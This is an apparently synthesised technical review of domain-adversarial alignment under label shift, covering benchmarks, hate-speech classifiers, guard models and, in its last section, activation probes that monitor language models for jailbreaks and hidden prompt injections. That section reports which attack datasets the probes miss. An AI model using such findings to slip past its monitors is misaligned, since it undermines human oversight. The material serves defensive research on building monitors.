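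RLSbench, a benchmark that Garg and colleagues released in 2023, is a much broader test. It contains 560 pairs of source and target domains drawn from 14 datasets of images, text and tabular records. Garg and colleagues used it to test 13 adaptation methods, including DANN and CDANN, a variant of DANN in which the discriminator also uses the classifier's predictions.

The benchmark is named after relaxed label shift, in which the class proportions can change by any amount and the appearance of each class can also change somewhat. This assumption is more realistic for moderation than strict label shift, since both the rate and the style of abuse usually differ on a new platform.

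Garg and colleagues drew the label proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 1. One setting controls how uneven the shares are, ranging from draws close to the original proportions to draws where a few classes make up most of the target and others almost disappear. Because the researchers resampled existing datasets, they could apply mild and severe shifts to the same pair of domains.

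Alignment often improved on the unadapted model when label proportions stayed stable, the condition it was designed for. When the proportions shifted severely, aligned models performed worse than the unadapted one. These failures were more widespread across the 13 methods than earlier work had suggested.

They also extended to self-training, which has no discriminator and does not try to match feature distributions. In self-training, a model labels the target items itself, and engineers then train it on those labels, usually keeping only the ones it assigns with high confidence. The lower bound for aligned features doesn't apply to this method, but it can fail in a different way when proportions shift. The classifier in the running example has a precision of 0.27 on live traffic. If engineers trained it on all its own flags, 73% of its new "harmful" examples would be harmless messages. A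 confidence cutoff would remove some of these, but the model's confidence also reflects the 30% base rate of its training data. Replacing DANN with another adaptation method therefore doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

### The two-step correction

Garg and colleagues also proposed a correction that works with most of these methods:

1. At each pass through the data, balance the classes. In the source, this means sampling equal numbers from each labelled class. The target has no labels, so the procedure uses the model's current predictions as stand-ins and samples equal numbers from each predicted class.
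2. After training, estimate the label proportions in the target and adjust the final classifier to them.

The first step changes which samples the alignment method matches. If both samples really are half harmful and half harmless, identical feature distributions no longer force errors. The second step restores the true proportions, which the classifier could not learn from balanced training data.

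The correction often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when label proportions shifted a lot, but changed it by less than half a point when they did not shift. Since the correction leaves the network and the alignment method unchanged, this is good evidence that the mismatch in proportions caused a substantial part of the failure.

Alignment may not have caused all of the recovered loss, because the second step would also help a classifier that had never been aligned. Knowing that a class is rare in the target is useful to any classifier. Only a gain from the first step alone would point specifically to the training procedure as the cause.

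The evidence on that step is mixed. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) tried balancing the target by predicted class on OfficeHome, a set of everyday-object images. Per-class accuracy, which weights every class equally, fell by about 1%. The researchers thought this sampling was likely to harm the features learned for the target, and they left it out of their method.

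Both results can be right because they use different measures. Adjusting a classifier toward the common classes can raise its overall accuracy while making it worse on the rare ones. This matters for a monitor, which is meant to find the rare class. If a company adjusts a classifier trained on balanced data to a base rate of 2%, a message must score above 98% on the balanced scale to be more likely harmful than not. Flagging only those messages would maximize accuracy but could miss a large share of the harm. A company that uses the second step should therefore choose its threshold by precision and recall.

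The first step has another problem when harm is rare. The classifier in the running example flags 670 of every 10,000 live messages. Of those, 180 are harmful, and the other 9,330 messages include 20 harmful ones. If half of a sample comes from the flagged messages and half from the rest, only about 13.5% of it is harmful.

| Data used for alignment | Harmful in source | Harmful in target | Difference |
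|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| Balanced with true labels | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Balanced with the classifier's predictions | 50% | 13.5% | 36.5 points |

In this example, trying to balance the classes increases the difference between the two domains' harm rates, which raises the minimum error that perfect alignment would cause on the balanced samples. The ratio between the rates improves, from 15 to about 3.7, but the difference would shrink only if the classifier's initial precision on live traffic were above about 44%. An image classifier that is right most of the time on every class easily meets the equivalent requirement, but many monitors would not. The average gains on RLSbench are therefore a poor guide to what the correction would do for a harm that makes up 2% of traffic or less.

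### A simulation in which only the labels shift

Simulations make it possible to change the label proportions without changing anything else, which is hard to do in real datasets and even harder to verify. In *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, Kharuk (2026) simulated air showers, the cascades of particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, as recorded by a grid of nine detector stations. A small neural network estimated the energy of each shower on a scale from 0 to 1.

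The task is therefore regression, where the network predicts a number instead of choosing a class. The distribution of energies corresponds to the base rate for a harm classifier.

The network learned to estimate energy from 40,000 labelled simulated showers whose energies were spread evenly over the range. For the alignment, a discriminator compared two further sets of 30,000 showers each, one standing in for simulated data and the other for unlabelled real measurements. Kharuk could make these sets differ in the shape of the recorded pulse, in how quickly the signal weakens away from the centre of the shower, and in the distribution of energies. The first two differences are conditional shifts, and the third is label shift.

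He measured success by the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of energies in the target, so lower is better. A network tested on data just like its training data reaches 0.003.

| What differs between the domains | Without adaptation | With DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse shape | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Signal falloff | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energies only (pure label shift) | 0.003 | 0.009 at λ = 0.05 |
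| Signal falloff and energies | 0.143 | 0.14 at best |

For both conditional shifts, DANN removed about 90% of the error. Under pure label shift, the unadapted network was already as good as it could be, because it had learned the correct relationship between signals and energy, which still held. The two sets differed only in their energy distribution, so the adversarial loss pushed the network to remove that difference from its features. Predictions for the target moved toward the energies in the simulated set.

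At λ = 0.05 the damage was modest. At λ = 0.15 and above, training collapsed. The error on the source grew about tenfold, and the predictions became unrelated to the true energies. Kharuk concludes that it is best not to adapt at all under pure label shift.

As in the argument from counting flags, perfectly aligned features would give the same average prediction in both sets. The true averages were 0.40 and about 0.29, so the average absolute errors in the two sets would have to add up to at least about 0.11. Without adaptation, the network's average error on data like its training data was about 0.005. At low λ, the network avoided most of the error that perfect alignment would cause, because its features never became fully aligned. The labelled showers covered every energy, so distorting the predictions for the target would have distorted them for the labelled showers too, and the ordinary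 training loss penalised this.

No single value of λ was safe in all cases. A value of 0.05 worked well for both conditional shifts, but it tripled the distance under pure label shift. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of shift is present can't tell from λ alone whether adaptation will help.

The exact values of λ mean little outside this simulation, because the network had only 23,500 adjustable weights and the simulated showers were much simpler than text. But the experiment shows alignment causing harm when there is nothing for it to fix, which the digit experiments and RLSbench can't show.

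### When both kinds of shift occur together

The last row of the table, which combines the two kinds of shift, is closest to what a moderation team faces. Without adaptation, the network compressed its estimates, with predicted energy rising by only 0.49 for each rise of 1 in true energy. With DANN, predicted energy rose by 1.22, so the predictions were stretched instead, and they were about as far from the true distribution as before. Kharuk tried a range of values for λ, and none did better.

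His explanation is that the second shift removes the protection the network had under pure label shift. When target showers look different from simulated ones, the network can change its predictions for them without affecting those for the labelled data, so the ordinary training loss no longer counteracts the pull toward the wrong energies. If the same holds for harm classifiers, a new platform whose users write differently *and* post less abuse is a worse case for DANN than one with less abuse alone, even though the difference in style is the reason to use DANN.

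Kharuk's remedy, adaptive domain adaptation, takes an older idea, weighting the source examples in the adversarial loss, and extends it to regression. After each pass through the data, it sorts the predicted energies into ten bins and weights the simulated showers in each bin by the fraction of the target set in that bin divided by the fraction of the simulated set in it. A bin that holds 20% of the target set and 10% of the simulated set gets a weight of 2. The weighted distribution of predicted energy in the simulated set then matches the target's, so the discriminator can detect only other differences between the two sets.

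When signal falloff also differed, weighting helped if the energy distributions were far apart and hurt if they were close. With average energies 0.3 apart, DANN's distance from the true distribution was between 0.09 and 0.29, depending on the falloff, and the weighted version's was between about 0.03 and 0.09. When the energy distributions matched, DANN's distance was 0.008 to 0.030, and the weighted version's was larger, at about 0.05. RLSbench's correction, by contrast, did almost no harm when there was no shift to correct.

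The weights come from the predictions of the network they are meant to correct, so errors can reinforce themselves. In one setting, the network overestimated energies, which increased the weight on high-energy showers and led it to overestimate further. With all three shifts present, the weighted version's distance reached about 0.12 in the hardest case, compared with 0.07 without adaptation. Repeating the procedure, each time starting from the energy distribution predicted in the previous round, reduced the distance in a similarly bad case from 0.113 to 0.045. In a milder case, repetition made the result slightly worse, from 0.055 to 0.062.

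### Deciding whether to adapt, and how strongly

Kharuk proposes a way to tell before training whether a shift calls for adaptation, without using target labels. He trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each item and then reconstructs it, on source data only, and compares its reconstruction error on the target with its error on source items it has not seen. Comparing the features of the two domains doesn't show whether adaptation is needed, because a change in label proportions alone makes them differ.

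If the target contains the same kinds of items as the source in different proportions, the autoencoder should reconstruct both sets about equally well. If the target items themselves look different, it should reconstruct them less well. The ratio of target to source error was 1.0 under pure label shift and about 20 under each of the conditional shifts, so any sensible threshold would have separated label shift from conditional shift.

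Text is unlikely to give such a clean separation. An autoencoder trained on one platform's messages would probably reconstruct new slang poorly whether or not the slang affected the harm classifier. It might also reconstruct coded abuse well, since coded abuse often consists of ordinary words with a new meaning. The ratio can therefore be near 1 even when there is a conditional shift. A high ratio doesn't show that DANN is safe either, because label shift may also be present, and DANN failed under that combination.

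If the engineer does adapt, the next problem is choosing λ. The discriminator's loss didn't help, because it settled at the value for pure guessing whether adaptation succeeded or failed. The features could still differ between domains when the loss was at that value. In the signal-falloff experiment, Kharuk trained a fresh classifier to identify the domain from the finished features. It was right 83% of the time without adaptation and 94% of the time after *successful* adaptation. The network had learned to use information about the falloff to estimate energy correctly in both domains, and that information also revealed the domain. The lower bound for aligned features therefore barely constrains this network, even though its discriminator's loss was consistent with perfect alignment.

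Kharuk instead trains the network several times at each λ, from different random starting points. He discards a λ if more than 30% of its runs have a source error over three times that of the unadapted network. From the rest, he picks the λ whose runs give the most similar estimates of the target's energy distribution. He excludes very low values because runs that adaptation has barely changed also give similar estimates. In his experiments, this rule always chose a λ whose distance was within 25% of the best available.

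Agreement between runs is a better guide than the stability of any one network, because a single network can be confidently wrong. But the rule only finds a good λ for a given method. When signal falloff and energies both differed, DANN with its best λ was still no better than not adapting the network, and an engineer would need some labelled target data to discover that.

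## Does alignment help or hurt toxicity and hate-speech classifiers?

Adversarial alignment is a common way to make hate-speech classifiers ignore the quirks of a particular platform, according to *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025). Testing it on hate speech is harder than testing it on digits, because two tweet datasets can differ in how much abuse they contain, what kind it is, and what their annotators counted as abuse. When all three differ, it is hard to tell which one made a classifier fail.

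### Moving classifiers between collections of tweets

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Cross-corpora Abusive Language Detection* (Bose, Illina and Fohr, 2021) used three public collections of tweets. Davidson is 83.2% abusive because its creators searched for words from a hate-speech lexicon. HatEval is 42.1% abusive and Waseem is 26.8%.

For each of the six possible transfers, they trained on labelled tweets from the source and unlabelled tweets from the target, then tested on other tweets from the target. Their baseline without adaptation was HateBERT fine-tuned on the source labels alone. HateBERT is a version of the language model BERT with extra training on abusive Reddit comments. Two of the adaptation methods were adversarial. HATN uses a gradient reversal layer, as DANN does, and an attention mechanism that picks out words useful in both domains. AAD trains BERT so that its features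 for target tweets resemble those for source tweets.

The scores below are macro F1, out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the abusive and non-abusive classes.

| Source → target | Difference in base rates (points) | No adaptation | HATN | AAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem → Davidson | 56.4 | 60.1 | 28.0 | 35.6 |
| Davidson → Waseem | 56.4 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 41.5 |
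| HatEval → Davidson | 41.1 | 63.8 | 61.5 | 55.2 |
| Davidson → HatEval | 41.1 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| HatEval → Waseem | 15.3 | 66.4 | 57.3 | 60.4 |
| Waseem → HatEval | 15.3 | 57.8 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Average | | 61.2 | 51.4 | 49.8 |

Both adversarial methods scored below the baseline on every transfer, and they did by far the worst from Waseem to Davidson. If the features were perfectly aligned, the error rates on these two datasets would add up to at least 0.564. With such features, a classifier that made no errors on Waseem would flag 26.8% of Davidson. Even if every flag were correct, its macro F1 on Davidson would be only 43. Both methods scored lower than that, and lower than the 45 a classifier would get by flagging every tweet.

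However, the losses don't rise steadily with the difference in base rates. Averaged over both methods and both directions, alignment lowered scores by 23 points where the base rates differed by 56 points, by 3 where they differed by 41, and by 5 where they differed by 15. Scores for the transfer from Davidson to HatEval had little room to fall, since even a classifier trained on HatEval scored only 51.9 on HatEval's difficult test set. Scores for the transfer from HatEval to Davidson could have fallen further, but HATN lost only 2.3 points there.

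Bose and colleagues also give counts of correct decisions for that transfer, which imply that HATN flagged about 58% of the Davidson test tweets and AAD about 46%, although 83% were abusive. Around 96% of the flags were correct, so nearly all the errors were missed abuse. A classifier that carried over the lower base rate of its source would fail in this way. But Bose and colleagues give no matching counts for the unadapted classifier, which may also have flagged too few tweets.

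### What else differed between the classifiers and the collections

The baseline started from HateBERT, which gave it an advantage over AAD, which started from ordinary BERT, and HATN, which used general-purpose word vectors. Another experiment by Bose and colleagues suggests that such differences can matter a great deal. PERL, an adaptation method without a discriminator, scored 48.1 from Waseem to Davidson when it used HateBERT with a frozen encoder, and 64.4 when training could adjust the whole encoder. Its average over the six transfers rose from 57.7 to 60.8, almost level with the baseline. Bose and colleagues did not run a similar comparison for the adversarial methods, so some of those methods' deficit may be unrelated to alignment.

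The two datasets also contained different kinds of abuse. In the version of Waseem that Bose and colleagues could still download, 99.3% of the abusive tweets were sexist, and the abuse was often subtle. The abuse in Davidson was mostly explicit and profane. This large conditional shift would make the transfer difficult at any base rate.

They tried to measure this shift through words that occur often in both collections and help to predict the source labels. For each word, they divided the number of abusive tweets containing it by the number of non-abusive ones, and checked whether the ratio indicated the same class in both collections. It did for only 18.8% of the words with Waseem as the source and Davidson as the target, compared with 51.4% with HatEval as the source. But these ratios also depend on how common abuse is in each collection. A word unrelated to abuse would have a ratio of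 about 0.4 in Waseem and 5 in Davidson, so it would appear to indicate non-abuse in one and abuse in the other even if people used it the same way in both.

Annotators can also disagree more about comments from one platform than from another. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) reported label agreement of 92.5% for comments from the question-and-answer site Zhihu but 62.5% for comments from the forum Tieba. If people can't agree on the labels for one platform, a classifier will appear to do badly there no matter how its developers trained it.

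Bose and colleagues blame "class-agnostic alignment", another name for marginal alignment, and warn that it can leave target tweets near the boundary between the classes. They don't single out base rates, but the two explanations overlap, because unequal base rates force errors under marginal alignment.

Unlabelled target tweets were still useful without alignment. When Bose and colleagues trained HateBERT to guess hidden words in the target's tweets before fine-tuning it on source labels, the average score rose from 61.2 to 62.9. The score for transfer from Waseem to Davidson rose from 60.1 to 67.1, although two other transfers got slightly worse. *IYKYK* (2025) found a similar benefit with extremist slang. Language-model training on text from the white supremacist forum Stormfront improved detection of anti-immigrant hate speech, and training on text from incel communities improved detection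 of misogyny.

Results on cyberbullying were more mixed. In *Representation Learning for Imbalanced Cross-Domain Classification*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues compared DANN with a neural network trained on rebalanced source data. About 24% of their Twitter posts were bullying, compared with 9% of those from Formspring, another social network. When transferring from Twitter to Formspring, DANN had the higher F1, 0.258 against 0.213. From Formspring to Twitter, DANN scored 0.362 and the rebalanced network 0.500, while a method based on the Wasserstein distance, like the one OpenAI used for moderation, scored 0.125.

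The difference in base rates is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the opposite results by itself. In the transfer from Formspring to Twitter, DANN's AUROC also fell from 0.673 to 0.602. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so flagging too few posts can't explain the whole loss. The baseline had the advantage of balanced classes. Cheng and colleagues left the data for the alignment methods unbalanced because balancing had lowered the F1 of most of these methods in preliminary tests.

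### One dataset with consistent labels

Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, suspected that Bose and colleagues got poor results mainly because their datasets were incompatible. Ludwig's team took all its posts from HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts that annotators labelled as normal, offensive or hateful under a single set of rules. The annotators also recorded which group each post concerned, even for normal posts, so the team could treat posts about race, religion and sexual orientation as three domains. They discarded posts about more than one group.

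They trained a small recurrent network in four ways. The first was ordinary training, and the second added copies of posts machine-translated into another language and back. The third also drew each class with equal probability, and the fourth added a discriminator with a gradient reversal layer. The scores are macro F1, this time out of 1, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Training | Source group | Target group |
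|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.483 | 0.450 |
| With translated copies | 0.490 | 0.455 |
| With translated copies and balanced classes | 0.513 | 0.475 |
| The same, with adversarial alignment | 0.517 | 0.496 |

Alignment helped, though only by 0.021 over the balanced classifier. The translated copies and balancing had together already added 0.025. Compared with the best unaligned classifier, alignment improved four of the six transfers and left the other two unchanged. The largest gain was from sexual orientation to race, where F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.48.

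Some of the gain may come from training on more text rather than from alignment. Scores also rose, from 0.475 to 0.487, on the group that appeared in neither the labelled nor the unlabelled training data. Gains were largest when the unlabelled posts concerned race, the group with the most posts. Self-training, which involves no alignment, reached a target F1 of 0.498, about the same as the adversarial method. The published averages don't include spreads, so it is also unclear how much they would vary between runs.

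Ludwig and colleagues don't say whether they used labels to sample the target posts, and what their result shows about base rates depends on this. They write that the adaptation runs used the same class-balanced sampling as the third classifier. That is easy for source posts, but balancing the target posts exactly would require their labels. If they did use the labels, the class proportions matched and alignment forced no errors. This would be a good test of alignment under ideal conditions, but a company without target labels couldn't reproduce it. If they drew the target posts at random, alignment helped even though the proportions probably differed somewhat.

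### Reversing the base rates

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, set the base rates themselves. They studied classifiers that learn from two labelled sources and then face the same two sources with different rates of harm. Their procedure was:

1. Select training data so that half of it comes from each source and half of it is harmful overall, but about 20% of source A is harmful and about 80% of source B.
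2. Train a classifier on both sources. For DANN, the discriminator tries to tell A from B.
3. Choose the training settings and the best checkpoint on validation data with the same rates.
4. Test on data in which about 80% of A is harmful and about 20% of B.

The shift parameter, α, is the share of A that is harmful divided by the share of B that is harmful. It is easier to read as a base-10 logarithm. A log α of −0.6 means a ratio of about 1 to 4, as in training, zero means equal rates, and +0.6 means a ratio of about 4 to 1, as in the reversed test. The overall rate of harm stays at one half throughout, so a change in that rate can't explain why a classifier fails the test.

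A classifier could learn to use the source as a shortcut. If it flagged everything from B and nothing from A, it would be right 80% of the time in training and 20% in the test.

Two of the datasets concern abuse. HateSpeech combines posts from a white supremacist forum with synthetic text. CivilComments, which is also part of RLSbench, contains comments on online articles. Its two "sources" here are comments that mention Black people and those that don't. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the items that remained after the selection, about 7,000 from HateSpeech and 8,200 from CivilComments.

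Their main measure is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. The groups here appear to be the two sources. Groups are usually combinations of domain and label, but changing only the proportions of those combinations shouldn't change a classifier's accuracy on any one of them, and here worst-group accuracy varies strongly with α. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs of the reversed test.

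| Method | CivilComments | HateSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
| DANN | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.02 |
| DANN with labels given to the discriminator | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.45 ± 0.03 |
| Upsampling | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| Downsampling | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.61 ± 0.05 |

Upsampling repeats items from the rarer combinations of source and label, while downsampling discards items from the more common ones. Both make harmful items equally common in the two sources. At these rates, downsampling discards about 60% of the training data, but it still gave the best results on both datasets.

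On CivilComments, DANN scored 6 points below ordinary training. With five runs of each, that gap is about twice its standard error, so it could be chance, especially since Tan and colleagues compared 17 methods with ordinary training. The one-point difference on HateSpeech is too small to distinguish from chance. Downsampling gained 21 points on CivilComments, almost nine standard errors, and 10 points on HateSpeech, about three standard errors.

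Choosing a better stopping point didn't fix ordinary training. Even at the checkpoint that scored best on the reversed test, accuracy on that test was far below accuracy on data like the training set. In the digit experiments with DANN, by contrast, target accuracy peaked early and then declined.

### Why alignment didn't remove the shortcut

DANN should have had a good chance of doing well in this test, since its discriminator penalizes the cue that misleads ordinary training. The reversal also favours it. Suppose training aligned the two sources perfectly, so that the classifier flagged half of each. It could catch all the harm in A while wrongly flagging 37.5% of the harmless items, and catch 62.5% of the harm in B without flagging any harmless items. Its training error rate would be 30% on each source, for a sum of 0.6, the minimum for perfect alignment. In the reversed test, the same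 classifier would have an error rate of 7.5% on each source, because harmless items are rare in A and harmful items are rare in B.

The error floor applies to the mix of items on which training aligned the features. When the mix changes, the features no longer match, which would help here.

DANN's actual scores suggest that it never came close to this kind of alignment. One reason may be that the validation data had the same base rates as the training data. Perfect alignment would have limited average validation accuracy to 70%, while relying on the source alone gave 80%, so a search for the best validation score would tend to reject any setting that aligned the features closely. Tan and colleagues also observed gaps in feature space between the sources that alignment methods such as MMD couldn't easily remove.

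Downsampling improved how well classifiers ranked harmful items above harmless ones when sources were pooled, but not on average within each source. The area under the precision–recall curve measures this ranking. With the two sources of CivilComments pooled, it was 0.66 for ordinary training, 0.64 for DANN and 0.85 for downsampling. When it was calculated separately for each source and then averaged, the figures were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.82, in the same order. On HateSpeech, downsampling raised the pooled figure from 0.69 to 0.80 but did not raise the average of the separate figures.

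Within each source, the ordinary classifier could tell harmful from harmless about as well as the downsampled one, but its scores were not comparable between sources. In training, the odds of harm were 16 times as high in B as in A, so a classifier that can recognize the source will raise every score in B accordingly, and that adjustment is wrong after the reversal. The similar performance within each source is strong evidence that unequal base rates caused ordinary training to fail, because a general inability to recognize harm would have lowered the within-source figures too.

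### The stress test

Tan and colleagues also tested each trained classifier at many values of log α between −1 and 1. Worst-group accuracy on the training distribution poorly predicted accuracy after a shift. But accuracy after a shift closely followed α, and a straight line explained 86% to 97% of the variation on HateSpeech and two sets of medical notes. They recommend that operators run this test on resampled labelled data before deployment, fit the line, and then track α in incoming data to estimate the classifier's performance.

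If the groups are the two sources, much of this relationship is arithmetic. Accuracy on one source is

accuracy = π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR)

where π is that source's base rate. Suppose a classifier catches 40% of the harm in source A and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless items. Its accuracy there is 84% when 20% of the items are harmful and 51% when 80% are. An operator who knows the true and false positive rates for each source can therefore calculate the whole line without running the test.

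The calculation assumes pure label shift within each source. Resampling guarantees this in an experiment, but new slang or a new kind of attack would violate the assumption. Tracking α also requires estimating the rate of harm in each source, either by labelling some live traffic or by another method.

Still, the stress test addresses a weakness of ordinary validation. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition that included safety classification, the multilingual classifier XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the test. The team switched to asking a large language model whether each query was harmful and searching the response for signs of a refusal, which scored 0.640.

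### How much of the damage comes from base rates?

Unlike Bose et al. and Ludwig et al., Tan et al. changed the base rates while holding the rest of the data fixed. They found that unequal rates can greatly reduce a text classifier's performance and that equalizing them recovers much of the loss. But the loss also occurred without alignment. Aligning with DANN didn't fix it and may have made it worse on CivilComments.

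The claim that alignment itself seriously harms abuse classifiers therefore rests mainly on Bose and colleagues' results. Their worst transfer looks much as the theory would predict, but the aligned classifiers were also at a disadvantage because the baseline had a better encoder and the kind of abuse changed. Ludwig and colleagues removed the problem of inconsistent labels and also balanced at least the source classes, so we can't tell from their better results which change mattered.

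A cleaner experiment would train the same network with and without a discriminator, on data with equal and unequal base rates, all drawn from one consistently labelled dataset. If alignment helped with equal rates and hurt with unequal ones, base rates would be the obvious explanation. None of the three studies tested all four conditions. Tan and colleagues came closest, missing only DANN on the downsampled data.

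Results at natural base rates suggest that the effect of alignment depends heavily on what the adversary removes. *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection* (Schäfer, Heid and Klinger, 2024) trained classifiers on CivilComments while an adversary tried to identify the groups that each comment mentioned. The training data excluded comments about religion. An adversary that predicted specific identities, such as Muslim or female, raised F1 on these held-out comments from 0.57 to 0.59 and lowered it on other comments from 0.65 to 0.64.

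Training against an adversary that predicts whether a comment mentions *any* identity didn't help on religion, and it lowered F1 on the other comments from 0.65 to 0.58. In this dataset, 61% of toxic comments mention an identity but only 40% of non-toxic ones do, so removing that information may also have removed information about toxicity. The evidence is thin because Schäfer and colleagues ran each version only once, and the same adversary lowered F1 by only 0.01 when they trained on all the data.

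### Large guard models

Many AI companies now use guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge whether prompts and responses are safe. No published study seems to have tested domain-adversarial training on large guard models under controlled base rates. The BERT results above may not hold for these models, since most are much larger than BERT and larger models may well rely on different cues.

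*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tries to improve generalization in another way, by training a guard model called ARBITER to reason about both possible verdicts. ARBITER came first in five of six comparisons on unfamiliar datasets between models with the same training data. This is encouraging, but the comparisons didn't vary the base rate.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) argues that guard models learn shortcuts because they are trained only to predict a label. Its model, LLaDA-Guard, instead scores how well the text fits each label and classifies by the difference. It had the best average rank on seven held-out benchmarks, even against models with stronger backbones. Scoring text this way may also help under label shift, because an operator could account for the new base rate separately, but the benchmarks don't test this.

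The method most similar to alignment is *UniGuard* (2026), which trains a guard model with 600 million parameters on matched versions of the same data in different formats, such as prompts, conversations and records of agents' actions. If every case appears in every format with the same label, the rate of harm is the same in each format, so making the formats look alike doesn't force the model to make errors. The model did much better than its base model on unfamiliar formats, but UniGuard's developers don't claim that it is robust to entirely new safety domains, policies or tools.

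## Does it help monitors that read a language model's activations?

To train a probe, engineers pass each labelled prompt through the language model, record the activations at one layer, and fit a small classifier to them. Fomin used the activations at the last token of the user's message, a list h of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression finds weights w and an offset b that make the score w·h + b high for malicious prompts and low for benign ones. The language model stays fixed, so DANN can make the features more similar only by training a small network between the activations and the final decision.

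### Where the training data come from

Probes are usually trained on a mix of datasets because labelled conversations are scarce for the behaviours companies most want to detect. One solution is to have a language model write the conversations, which *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes as the standard recipe. Another is to combine public datasets. Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or software tool output.

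Google DeepMind also used training data from several sources for the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The data included attacks labelled by security experts, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and ordinary traffic from one Google product. It also included synthetic multi-turn conversations in both malicious and harmless versions, so their format alone didn't reveal the label.

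Many public datasets contain only harmful prompts or only benign ones. AdvBench, for example, contains only harmful requests, and Dolly contains only ordinary instructions. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by training probes on one benign dataset and one malicious one. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two datasets. But a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on Alpaca (benign) and ForbiddenQuestions (malicious) caught only 15.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 7.5% of those in HarmBench.

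Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept their structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, which is strong evidence that they had relied on the phrasing.

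### Testing on datasets the probe has never seen

In his main test, leave-one-dataset-out, Fomin trained a probe on every dataset except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. He merged two similar password datasets, so there were 17 rounds. For comparison, he ran ordinary cross-validation, in which the training and test prompts come from the same datasets.

| Language model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, unseen datasets |
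|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The averages combine very different results across datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of the prompts in HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly's prompts and 17.4% of the Enron emails. Results on one model also did not reliably predict results on another. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

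Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, so he has a commercial interest in attack detection. But his main result is unfavorable to the kind of detector he built.

### What DANN and projection did

Fomin tried several ways to make the probe less dependent on the dataset. The standard Llama-3.1-8B probe had an overall accuracy of 81.8% on unseen datasets, and the table shows how each method changed that figure.

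| Intervention | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DANN | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Removing 16 random directions | −0.02 |
| Giving small datasets more weight | −0.5 or −1.0, depending on the weights |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Removing shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

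DANN had a small effect on average, but it gained 13 points on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, and lost 9 points on the password attacks in Mosscap. Fomin found no settings that both improved overall accuracy and gave stable results across random starting points, though his search was not exhaustive.

Projection is a simpler way to remove information about the dataset. Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that mattered most to a classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from, removed them from every prompt's activations, and trained the probe on what remained. If the model represented harm and dataset identity along separate directions, this should have barely reduced the probe's ability to detect harm.

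Removing the 16 directions lowered performance by 1.75 points, far more than removing random directions did. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email attacks, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin also found that 9.2% of the original probe's weight vector lay within those directions, compared with 0.4% for random ones. He concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify attacks.

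### How base rates could contribute

The theorem on aligned features suggests one reason for this overlap, though Fomin did not test this explanation. His wholly malicious and wholly benign datasets have base rates of 1 and 0. If the features of a malicious dataset and a benign one matched perfectly, the probe's error rates on the two would add up to 1 at any threshold.

Including the other datasets would make this only slightly less severe. Given the size of each of the 17 datasets and its share of malicious prompts, a probe with perfectly aligned features would do best by flagging 40% of the prompts in each. It would still mislabel at least 39% of all prompts, compared with 47% for a probe that flagged nothing. Since DANN barely changed overall accuracy, training probably fell far short of perfect alignment.

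The same reasoning applies to projection. A classifier can use harm itself to distinguish AdvBench from Dolly, so some of the 16 directions would probably carry information about harm even if the model represented harm and formatting quite separately.

Base rates can't explain the whole pattern, though. BIPIA is 95% malicious and Mosscap 100%, yet DANN helped on one and hurt on the other. The test dataset also wasn't used in the alignment, so the theorem gives a lower bound on its errors only if its features match those of the training data. And on five datasets with a substantial share of both labels, accuracy was 12.5 points lower in the leave-one-dataset-out test than in cross-validation, so the loss of performance on unseen data wasn't limited to single-label datasets.

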